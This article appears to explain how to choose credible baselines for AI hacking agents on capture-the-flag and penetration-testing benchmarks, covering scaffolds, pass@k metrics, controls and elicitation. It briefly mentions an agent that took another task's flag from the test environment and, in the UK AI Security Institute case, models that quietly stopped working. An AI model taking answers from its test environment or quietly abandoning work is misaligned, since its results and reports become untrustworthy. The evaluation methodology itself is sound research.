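# What makes an AI agent a credible baseline on a capability benchmark

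## What a baseline is and what the word claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems and compare their results to a reference result, called the baseline. A score of 60% looks like a small improvement over a baseline of 55% but a large one over a baseline of 5%, so the choice of baseline considerably affects what the score seems to prove.

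The choice gets harder when the system under test is an agent. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a scaffold to open a file or run a program. The scaffold (often called a "harness") is the software that connects the model to tools, returns their output to the model, keeps a memory of the session and decides when to stop. A model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and act on the results is a tool-agent.

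*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the working loop of such an agent. The model reads the memory and writes a response that contains a command. The framework executes the command and collects the output. The scaffold then adds the response and the output to the memory, and the loop starts again. The paper's own agent remembered only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, and it had 15 rounds in which to submit an answer. Design choices like these affect scores. When the team replaced one-off commands with a terminal that keeps a session open, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17.5% to 20% and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. On 40 tasks that is one task gained and three lost, with models from 2024, so it is weak evidence. But it does show why a score belongs to a combination of model, scaffold and budget, and why naming only the model describes it incompletely.

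### From task to flag

Much of the argument about baselines concerns hacking benchmarks. Most older hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the solver must find and submit a hidden string called the flag. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a task has a description, some starter files and an evaluator that contains the right answer.

In an invented example, the task description reads: "The baker has hidden the name of tomorrow's loaf. The flag has the form flag{...}." One starter file contains the line `iodj{ubh_euhdg}` and the other contains a hint, "three steps forward, every time". The benchmark software starts a container, which is an isolated and disposable computing environment, copies in the files and passes the description to the agent. The agent's first command lists the folder and its second prints both files. The model then writes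 a short script that moves every letter back three places in the alphabet. The script prints `flag{rye_bread}`, the agent submits that string, and the evaluator confirms the match and scores the task 1. A wrong answer or running out of rounds would score 0.

In real tasks, the flag typically sits on a server with a security flaw that the agent has to exploit to reach it. The evaluator still only compares two strings, so it has no information about how the agent got its answer. An agent that guessed "rye_bread", or whose model had seen the puzzle and its answer in training, would also score 1. A matching flag therefore cannot establish a clean solve, which is a pass with no sign that the agent looked the answer up or took it from the test environment. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) partly addresses this by planting a fresh random flag before each attempt,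 which makes a memorised flag useless. The paper notes that a model may still know how a public challenge works.

### The suites

Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence on hacking agents discussed in the sections that follow.

InterCode-CTF is the easiest. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. Later users dropped tasks that no longer worked or that their agents could not attempt, so published scores are out of 100, 85 or 81.

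Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It grades each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The XBOW suite contains 104 small web applications, each with a deliberate vulnerability and a hidden flag. XBOW, a security company, commissioned them from outside firms that do penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses). Waisman (2024) announced the suite's public release in *XBOW validation benchmarks*.

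*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. Instead of a flag, the agent must submit an input that crashes the program as it was before the vulnerability was repaired but does not crash the repaired version. Several AI developers report CyberGym results in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

### Four things people call a baseline

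A floor is the score of an agent that makes no serious attempt. It supports the modest claim that results well above it reflect some skill at the tasks. Floors are rare in this literature, and the nearest example comes from a test for contamination. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) suspected that models had seen InterCode-CTF in training, so they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns on each. It got nine right. Seven of those took one or two turns, which the team read as a sign that the tasks were straightforward. This floor is a high one because the agent used a capable language model, whereas a program that submits nothing would score zero on any flag-based suite. Still, solving nine tasks on InterCode-CTF is not enough to show that an agent can hack.

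A control is the system under test with one part removed or replaced. Using a control as a baseline implies that this part caused the difference in score. The comparison only works if the model, tasks, budget and scoring rule stay the same. Wang and colleagues use "baseline" in roughly this sense for a CyberGym setting in which the agent gets the code without a description of the vulnerability. Comparing that score with the score on the main task gives an estimate of how much the description helps. For the same reason, Dhakal and colleagues call plain agents, which are general-purpose tool-agents with no components built for hacking, a "necessary control condition" for anyone who credits a specialised scaffold with a high score.

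A control can also be too weak to be informative. The blog post *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an example in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. A scaffold in which a supervisor directs specialised teams exploited about 13% of them at best when it ran on GPT-4o. The benchmark's makers included the same scaffold with Llama 3.1 as a baseline, and it exploited none. This result shows that the scaffold was not enough without a capable model, but not how much the scaffold added to GPT-4o's performance.

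A reference score is a fixed point for tracking progress. Waisman writes that XBOW wanted its tasks to establish "a measurement and improvement baseline", and he reports an 85% success rate for the company's own system. Someone who reports a reference score claims only that a system reached that level under certain conditions at a certain time, not why it did. Others must be able to reproduce those conditions, but the post gives neither the number of attempts nor the budget behind the 85%. Another team that reached 85% a year later would therefore not know whether it had matched XBOW's result.

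A baseline can also be the previous best result, and beating it supports the claim that the new system ranks above everything published so far. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that on MHBench, a set of 40 emulated computer networks, the previous best system running Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 networks, and a new scaffold called Incalmo raised that to 37. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck and suggests that the scaffold mattered a great deal. It cannot show which part of the scaffold was responsible, because the two systems differ in many ways. Incalmo's developers ran controls to find out, and when they removed the layer that lets the model plan in high-level actions such as "scan" or "move to another machine", the success rate dropped to zero.

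A single paper can use the word in more than one sense without telling the reader. Turtayev and colleagues call their simplest agent the baseline; with GPT-4 and one attempt per task, it solved 40 of 85 tasks. A few pages later, they remove components from their best agent to see which ones matter, and the row labelled "Baseline" is now the full version of that agent, which solved 81 of 85 tasks in up to five attempts. Both uses are normal, since a baseline can be the starting point for adding components or for removing them. But a reader looking for the paper's InterCode-CTF baseline could come away with either 47% or 95%.

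### Counting runs

Those two figures also differ in the number of attempts, one versus five, which is a separate problem. Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with identical settings, as Turtayev and colleagues found early on. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at every task in a suite. Researchers have three common ways to turn several runs into a score.

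Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run, or the average of that share over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k runs. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the share it solves in all k runs. The table shows three runs of an invented agent on five tasks.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | yes | yes |
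| B | solved | solved | failed | yes | no |
| C | solved | failed | solved | yes | no |
| D | failed | solved | solved | yes | no |
| E | failed | failed | failed | no | no |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% | pass@3 = 80% | pass^3 = 20% |

Every run in the table scores 60%, but the agent solves different tasks in different runs. From the same correct table, someone could report 20% (tasks solved in every run), 60% (tasks solved in a single run) or 80% (tasks solved in at least one run). Real agents vary in a similar way. In Dhakal and colleagues' experiment, one plain agent ran twice on the 104 tasks of the XBOW suite. It solved 70 tasks in each run, but only 59 in both runs and 81 in at least one.

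When there are more runs than k, the usual formulas average over every way of choosing k of them. Suppose an agent has made n runs and solved a given task in c of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k as

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who introduced the stricter measure, estimate it as

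$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the proportion of k-run selections that contain no successes, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the proportion that contain only successes. For example, the agent solved task B in runs 1 and 2 but not run 3, which gives three possible pairs of runs for k = 2. All three pairs include a success, so the task adds a full point to pass@2. Only one pair has two successes, so the task adds a third of a point to pass^2. Over the five tasks, pass@2 is 80% and pass^2 is 40%. When k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n.

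The average success rate alone doesn't determine how often at least one of three attempts succeeds. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, at least one attempt would succeed about 94% of the time. The rate in the table is 80%, because no attempt succeeded on task E.

Which measure is appropriate depends on how much a failed attempt matters. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best sample. That is fairly realistic in a CTF, where a solver usually knows a flag on sight, and someone worried about attackers may care a lot about what an agent manages once in ten tries. Yao and colleagues studied customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks in a single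 trial, but its pass^8 was about 25%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as the upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

A comparison can mislead when its two sides use different measures. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 12.5% on Cybench from a single attempt and 17.5% as the best of three. An author who compared a best-of-three score with someone else's single-attempt score could report a gain of five percentage points without having improved anything.

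### Two opposite errors

That is one instance of the first error, comparing a new system with something too weak. The weaker system may run on an older model, stop after fewer steps, lack tools that the new system has or get fewer attempts. These differences inflate the reported gain, which the author then credits to whatever is new in the system.

The opposite error is to adopt a high score as the reference before anyone has repeated or checked it. The score may come from a single lucky run, or include flags that the agent looked up, and it makes the general level of capability look higher than it is. If the 80% in the table became "the baseline" for that agent, readers would expect it to solve four tasks out of five when it normally solves three. A later system that solved 70% in a single run would look worse, though it would be a real improvement.

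The highest score any plain agent has achieved with the same model is a demanding baseline for a new scaffold. But the highest of many noisy scores is also the one most likely to have been raised by luck or by a leak in the test environment. Using a stronger baseline is therefore good advice only if researchers have some way to tell whether its score is inflated.

Researchers have put forward four views of what makes an agent a credible baseline. The first is that it should be a matched control, with the same model and budget as the new system but without its specialised parts. The second is that it should be a simple agent that someone has made a fair effort to get working. The third is that the exact tasks, repairs and grader should be preserved so that others can rerun the result. The fourth is that no score should serve as a reference until someone has audited it for solves that were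 not clean. Whichever view they hold, researchers also disagree about how many runs and models a baseline needs, and whether a provisional result can be called a baseline while it is still being checked.

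## The baseline as an experimental control

Machine-learning researchers learned to ask for matched controls because reported gains kept disappearing once somebody set up the older method properly. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) gave several language-model designs the same thorough automatic tuning, and the LSTM, a standard design, beat newer ones that had claimed to surpass it. In recommender systems, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) found that six of seven neural methods did not consistently beat simple, well-tuned ones. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural methods. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found that 76 of 82 articles applying machine learning to fluid equations claimed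 to beat a standard numerical method, and attributed this partly to weak baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), automatically constructed simple baselines still matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents have the same problem. It compared three published agents with three simple ones built for the study, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The experiment is now dated, and its best model was GPT-4. The published agents have elaborate ways of improving a first draft: LDB debugs the code, Reflexion writes comments on what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores alternative solutions. Of the simple agents, "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, whenever its code fails the example tests that come with the problem.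 "Warming" does the same while gradually raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one when the code fails the tests.

| Agent | Accuracy (average of five runs) | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
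| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

In "AI Agents That Matter", Reflexion and LATS scored lower on HumanEval than a single call to GPT-4 without an agent. LDB did better, but not significantly better than warming, which retries the model at rising temperatures and cost less than half as much. If retrying produces the same improvement, the results give no reason to credit debugging or reflection, though the paper leaves open whether such techniques help on harder problems. It also found that published comparisons could exaggerate the gap between agents and baselines, because many published agent scores were higher than the best of five reruns and some published baseline scores were lower than the worst.

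### Two changes at once

With hacking agents the problem is harder to spot, because a new system often comes with a new model as well as a new scaffold. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, reported that MAPTA, their system for attacking web applications, solved 80 of the 104 XBOW tasks (76.9%) with GPT-5. *AWE* (2026) then used MAPTA as the baseline for a system of specialised agents that ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and solved 51.9%. The paper attributes MAPTA's lead to its freedom to run any code it likes, and AWE's much lower cost ($7.73 for the whole suite, against $21.38) to its specialised design. Both explanations are plausible, but GPT-5 may also simply solve more tasks and cost more to run. Dividing the 25-point gap between scaffold and model would require a run that changes only one of them.

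Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, provide the data to show how badly such comparisons can go wrong. They ran five existing hacking agents on XBOW with several models and reported the best of three attempts. These are the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% |
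| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% |

Every system scored higher with GPT-5 than any system did with GPT-4o. AutoPT scored lower than VulnBot with both models, by 11 points on one and 5 on the other. But a paper that compared AutoPT using GPT-5 with VulnBot using GPT-4o could have reported that AutoPT won, 40% to 39%.

The team also attributes the shrinking differences between scaffolds to improvements in models, since many components made up for weaknesses that models no longer have to the same degree. PentestGPT, for example, summarises earlier output because models used to run out of space for it, and other systems split the work among several agents because models used to lose track of long instructions. On XBOW, the range between the best and worst systems narrowed modestly, from 12 points to 9. The team's description of gaps shrinking "by over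 half" depends on measuring them relative to the lowest score.

All these comparisons lack a plain agent running on the same model. If such an agent does nearly as well as the specialised system, most of that system's score came from the model and ordinary tools, even if the score looked impressive next to those of older systems.

### Three coding agents on XBOW

Dhakal and colleagues built their study around this argument, using three command-line coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, as their plain agents. Attacking a small web application is largely a matter of writing a script that sends requests, reading the responses and changing the script. Coding assistants routinely do this kind of work, so the team considered them a fair stand-in for a capable general agent. None of them has a security planner, a library of attacks or a search procedure for choosing between lines of attack.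 They were plain only in the software around the model, since they ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

All three agents ran on GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. For each task, the benchmark software started the web application, planted a new random flag and placed the agent in an isolated environment with a randomly named working folder and the target's address. It stopped any attempt once the cost reached $0.75. An attempt counted as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the agent's transcript. Each agent attempted all 104 tasks twice.

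The team then tried to improve the strongest of the three, Codex, by giving it instructions about security testing. One version added a detailed task prompt, and the other replaced the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task.

| Agent and prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Solved at least once | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default prompt | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
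| OpenCode, default prompt | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi, default prompt | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex, whole-system security prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

Codex's lead in the first run was larger than chance would easily produce. McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not, gave p-values of 0.015 against OpenCode and 0.023 against Pi. Codex also cost more than twice as much, because the other two stopped earlier on tasks they were failing. But the extra spending does not fully explain its lead. Two runs of OpenCode cost $23.86 and together solved 67 tasks, fewer than the 70 Codex solved in one run for $27.71.

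Codex averaged 70 tasks with its default instructions, 64 with the whole-system security prompt and 61 with the detailed security prompt, and each run with a security prompt cost about a sixth more. With two runs per condition, some of the drop in score may be noise, and the better whole-system run came within two tasks of the default. The cautious reading is that the prompts did not help. This matters because many specialised systems include long security prompts, and their developers may have assumed that these contribute to the result. Dhakal and colleagues advise comparing any prompt-heavy design with the unmodified agent before calling it an architecture.

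### The architecture residual

With a plain agent in place, the team could put a number on what a specialised scaffold adds. They call it the architecture residual:

$$\Delta = P - C$$

P is the published score of the specialised system. C is the average single-run score of the plain agent on the closest available model. For MAPTA, which ran on GPT-5, the sum is

$$\Delta = 76.9 - 67.3 = 9.6 \text{ points},$$

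or ten tasks out of 104. The other comparison is with PentestGPT V2, which Deng and colleagues built after testing the five older systems. It adds ready-made interfaces to 38 security tools, a planner that estimates how difficult each line of attack will be, and a memory outside the model. On GPT-5.2 it comes to

$$\Delta = 85.0 - 79.8 = 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

Dhakal and colleagues also offer a scale for interpreting the difference between the two systems' scores. Up to 5 points, the systems are practically comparable. Between 5 and 15, the architecture may help, and someone should look at the individual tasks. Above 15, the architecture gives a substantial advantage.

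PentestGPT V2 falls just inside the middle band but probably belongs in the "practically comparable" band with Codex. According to the text of Deng and colleagues' paper, 85% was the best of three trials and the mean was 83%, although a table caption describes the same figures as means. The Codex figure of 79.8% is an average of two runs, so the difference between the averages is 3.2 points.

The contrast with Deng and colleagues' own comparisons is the best argument for this approach. They ran their four baselines, all older systems, on the same model as PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2. The baselines scored between 50% and 61%, so PentestGPT V2 appeared to be 24 points ahead of the best of them. Deng and colleagues also ran a stripped-down version of their own system, with direct command-line access and none of the new components, and it scored 54%. Adding the tool interfaces brought it to 68%, the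 planner to 77% and the memory to 85%. These are proper controls, and they suggest that each component helped that stripped-down agent. But Codex, an off-the-shelf coding assistant, reached almost 80% on the same model with none of those components, so it achieved most of the 31-point gain that PentestGPT V2 made over its bare version.

A residual is only as informative as the plain agent used to calculate it. If Dhakal and colleagues had used OpenCode, which averaged 53.4%, as the baseline, MAPTA's residual would have been 23.5 points. With Pi, it would have been 26.9. Either figure would count as a substantial advantage on their scale. Because the model and tasks were the same, an author who wanted a flattering result could have chosen either agent and truthfully called it a model-matched control. This is why the team first compared plain agents and kept the strongest.

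General-purpose scaffolds differ this much on other benchmarks too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It describes the scaffold as the largest single influence on performance there. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for measuring how much a model can do. The commercial product seems the better control for a specialised scaffold, since a minimal standard scaffold would be easy to beat.

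The average also hides differences between types of task. Both teams count 13 XBOW tasks that involve server-side template injection, in which the attacker gets the software that assembles a web page to run code. MAPTA, the specialised system, solved 85% of these, and Codex on GPT-5 solved 50%. Both teams also count 23 tasks on cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants a script that runs in another user's browser. MAPTA solved 57% of these and Codex about 72%. MAPTA's lower score on cross-site scripting, where a browser matters most, does not fit the suggestion by Dhakal and colleagues that specialised systems may gain most from components such as built-in browser control.

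### How a baseline expires

In the last part of the experiment, the team kept Codex and its default prompt but changed the model. GPT-5 averaged 67.3%, GPT-5.2 averaged 79.8%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3%. The two GPT-5.2 runs solved 84 and 82 tasks, and both GPT-5.5 runs solved 96. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points, more than twice the larger of the two residuals.

The spending limit per task also rose, from $0.75 to $1.50 and then to $5.00, which may explain some of the improvement. To check this, the team counted only the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved for $0.75 or less each. There were 89, more than the 81 that GPT-5 solved in two runs combined. This is an estimate, because an agent actually held to the lower limit might have been cut off at a different point, but the larger budget clearly does not account for most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens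 (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as GPT-5.2.

A plain-agent baseline is a valid control only for systems that run on the same model, so a team using a later model has to run the plain agent again. Codex, for example, solves 67.3% of XBOW on GPT-5 and 92.3% on GPT-5.5. Suppose a team runs a new scaffold on GPT-5.5 and solves 90%. Against the GPT-5 baseline, it could report a gain of almost 23 points, even though its scaffold scored 2.3 points lower than Codex on the same model.

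Something similar has already happened to PentestGPT V2. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that its highest XBOW score with Claude Opus 4.5 was 91%, with a mean of 89% over three trials. By July, plain Codex on GPT-5.5 had scored higher without any security components. A score of 91% is therefore no longer evidence that XBOW requires a specialised system. The architecture may still have helped Opus 4.5, since nobody has reported a comparable plain-agent run with that model.

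Better scaffolds and test environments can make a baseline expire as well. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in its own version of SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and Epoch re-evaluated key models and left results from before the upgrade out of its default graph. Had it kept them, a model tested in March would have looked better than one tested in January partly because of the upgrade. (Epoch now marks the benchmark itself as flawed.)

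Rising scores also leave less room for a residual. Codex on GPT-5.5 misses only eight XBOW tasks, so a perfect scaffold on that model would have a residual of just 7.7 points. For the same reason, the drop from 9.6 points for MAPTA to 5.2 for PentestGPT V2 is poor evidence that scaffolds matter less with better models. The two residuals are nearly the same share of the tasks that the plain agent missed, 29% and 26%. The second falls to 16% with PentestGPT V2's mean score, but a difference of a few tasks between two different systems can't establish a trend.

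### How well the residuals hold up

Dhakal and colleagues compared their own Codex runs with published scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 instead of rerunning those agents. They fairly call this a descriptive comparison. The tasks were also not exactly the same, because about 40 of the targets needed repairs and David and Gervais had made their own repairs.

The models also differed more than their names suggest. David and Gervais ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Codex ran it at medium. Deng and colleagues found that turning on a model's extended reasoning usually added 6 to 10 points on XBOW with any scaffold they used. Turning reasoning on is probably a bigger change than going from medium to high, but the range shows that reasoning settings could account for a good part of MAPTA's 9.6 points. The way a scaffold connects to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a 23-point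 difference on τ-bench, reported by the model developer MiniMax, between two ways of calling the same model.

Those 9.6 points are hard to credit to MAPTA's architecture because David and Gervais turned most of it off for XBOW. In its full form, MAPTA has a coordinator that delegates to other agents and a separate agent that checks whether exploits work. David and Gervais judged the XBOW applications simple enough for the coordinator to work alone, running shell commands and Python code. In that form, MAPTA is similar to a plain agent. Dhakal and colleagues nevertheless list "multi-agent roles" among its components and take the residual as a sign that the specialised harness helps. But the coordinator worked alone, so cooperation between agents can't explain the ten extra tasks. Reasoning effort, the spending limit, the prompt and ordinary variation between runs are all possible causes, and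 nobody has tested them separately.

Cost is the strongest point in MAPTA's favour. MAPTA spent an average of $0.206 per task, against $0.266 for Codex at the same GPT-5 prices, and still solved more. A comparison of scores alone would not show this. Dhakal and colleagues point out that two Codex runs together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA. Those two runs cost $55.42 and MAPTA's single run cost $21.38, so the plain agent spent 2.6 times as much to catch up. A second try is legitimate in a capture-the-flag exercise, but Kapoor and colleagues would want to see what MAPTA could do with the same money.

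The equivalent claim for PentestGPT V2 is weaker. Its reported cost of $0.18 per task is a median, while the $0.486 for Codex on GPT-5.2 is an average, which a few expensive failures can pull far above the median. Codex's failed attempts on GPT-5.2 cost $1.43 on average, close to the nominal limit of $1.50. This suggests that many of them ended because they reached the limit, although the comparison is inexact because the team later recalculated these costs with different prices. If many did end that way, a higher limit might have reduced the residual further.

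Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI designed it around its own models, and Dhakal and colleagues tested only those. With a Claude model or an open one, OpenCode or Pi might be the strongest plain agent, or all three might do worse and leave specialised scaffolds with a larger residual. This hardly weakens the case for using Codex as the control for GPT models, because a control should be the best plain agent available for the model in question. But researchers who use other models have to repeat the selection.

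These objections show that neither residual is precise, and that for PentestGPT V2 even the sign is uncertain when averages are compared. The claim that specialised scaffolds raise scores on XBOW is therefore weaker than Dhakal and colleagues suggest. Their broader finding, that a general coding assistant reproduces most of the published performance on the same model, is much safer, because overturning it would take errors several times larger than any described here. The case for running a plain agent on the same model does not depend on the size of the residuals.

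Architecture may still matter more on longer tasks. Deng and colleagues estimate that XBOW tasks typically take one to three steps, which leaves little for a planner to do. They also tested PentestGPT V2 on GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines where an attack has to chain five to ten steps. The stripped-down version took over two machines. Adding the tool interfaces made no difference, while the planner and the memory each added one more machine, as one would expect if planning were the real obstacle. But the control was the same bare agent that scored 54% on XBOW, about 26 points below Codex on the same model. The study has no result for Codex or a comparable coding assistant on GOAD, so it cannot establish whether such an agent would also have stopped at two machines.

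## The baseline as a simple agent given a fair chance

A control can have the same model, tasks and budget as the new system and still do much worse than its model allows, as Deng and colleagues' stripped-down agent did compared with Codex. Elicitation means closing that gap by finding the prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget that let the model perform as well as it can. Many researchers therefore hold that a simple agent's score counts as a baseline only after someone has made a reasonable effort at elicitation.

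A neglected baseline makes the model look weaker than it is and the next system look better. On InterCode-CTF, for example, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt with a crude agent and 71 with a better but still simple one. A reader who saw only the score of 26 would conclude that GPT-4o fails more than two-thirds of a set of high-school exercises. If somebody then built a specialised system on GPT-4o that solved 75, it would gain 49 tasks over the crude agent but only four over the better one.

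Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. In one case it describes, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised a score on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that were missing from the default scaffold. An attacker with the same model would quickly install the missing packages, so a failure caused by their absence is almost no evidence about the risk. In another case, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that they had underestimated models because some refused to continue and others quietly stopped working on the task.

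### From 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF has the best-known history of this kind. In its first published test, in 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. That December, Google's *Gemini* (2023) report described capture-the-flag tests in which Google's models could use a command line. The best of them solved various entry-level challenges, but all "struggled with challenges involving longer-range exploration and planning".

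In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 29%. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) described this as poor performance and noted that Gemini Ultra 1.0 was only marginally ahead of the open-source model Lemur-70B-Chat.

In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported a record 72 of 100 with *EnIGMA*, a scaffold that lets an agent work with interactive programs instead of sending one-off commands. They credited the record to these new tools. Three months later, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85 (95%) with a plain agent that they had deliberately barred from using interactive tools. They concluded that earlier studies "did not access the full extent of models' capabilities".

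### What Palisade changed

The Palisade team started from the agent that came with the benchmark. It could take ten actions per task and was given only its last five actions and their outputs, with each output limited to 500 characters. The team then read the logs to find out what was going wrong.

The paper gave the agent its full history and raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters. With the old memory, the agent could lose a clue five commands after seeing it, so this was probably a substantial improvement, but the paper has no separate figure for its effect.

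Agents had also often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. The team raised the limit from 10 turns to 12, and the final agent had 30. Returning that agent to 10 turns lowered its score from 81 tasks to 77.

Some failures were formatting errors. The team switched on a GPT-4o feature called structured output, which helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags in the right form. Without it, the final agent solved 73 tasks, eight fewer than with it. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini had only a slightly larger effect, with ten fewer tasks solved. The team also moved the agent to Kali Linux and installed packages that the model had tried to use. Without the additional packages, the agent solved three fewer tasks.

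The team then varied how the agent worked. In the "Plan&Solve" version, the agent looked at the files, wrote a plan, followed it and planned again before the sixth turn. In the "ReAct" (reasoning and acting) version, the model wrote a thought before every command. "ReAct&Plan" combined the two and used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write a single plan before turn 12. The team also tried "Tree of Thoughts", in which the agent tested five possible commands at each step and continued from the two most promising.

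These are Turtayev and colleagues' results on the 85 tasks:

| Agent | Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 | 40 | 53 (ten attempts) |
| Original | GPT-4o | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) |
| Original | o1-preview | 49 | not run |
| Plan&Solve | not stated | 56 | not run |
| Tree of Thoughts | not stated | 62 | not run |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
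| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

The paper's chart understates the improvement. It compares ReAct on GPT-4o, at 71 tasks, with the original agent at 49, which matches the result for o1-preview. When both agents used GPT-4o, the score rose from 26 to 71. That 45-task gain reflects all the changes together, including longer memory and better tools, although the team calls ReAct its most significant improvement.

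Repeated attempts helped the original GPT-4o agent more than the two better agents. The original agent solved 17 more tasks with ten attempts than with one, while ReAct and ReAct&Plan each solved only five more with five attempts. But the original agent still solved far fewer tasks with ten attempts than ReAct did with one (43 against 71), so more attempts did not make up for a bad scaffold.

The smaller differences are less reliable. When the team removed one component at a time from the final agent, most removals led it to solve two to four fewer tasks, and the team reports only one result for each. Repeating the experiment could easily have changed their order. Only the structured output and the choice of model had clearly larger effects.

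### How comparable the percentages are

The three percentages come from different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. Abramovich and colleagues scored EnIGMA on all 100. If we count the 15 dropped tasks as failures, Palisade's agent solved 81% in five attempts and 76% in one, so its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 points to nine with five attempts, or four with one. If we instead count only the 85 tasks that Palisade kept, EnIGMA solved at most 72 of them, or 85%.

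The size of the DeepMind set is uncertain. Palisade's results table gives it as 81 tasks, but the appendix lists 22 tasks that DeepMind excluded, which would leave 78. The difference hardly matters, since 24 is 30% of 81 and 31% of 78.

The number of attempts matters more. Palisade's 95% is pass@5, but its comparison with earlier work does not give the number of attempts behind the 29% or the 72%. Counting rules can vary widely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds out of between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge's complexity, though Google may have used a different rule in 2024.

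The largest difference is the model. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade used GPT-4o, so some of the rise from 29% to 95% may reflect a better model. Some may also reflect memorization. While working on task 16, one of Palisade's agents used a web address that belonged to task 54 and got task 54's flag. Palisade suspects that OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark, and says this may explain why GPT models started from a higher score than Gemini.

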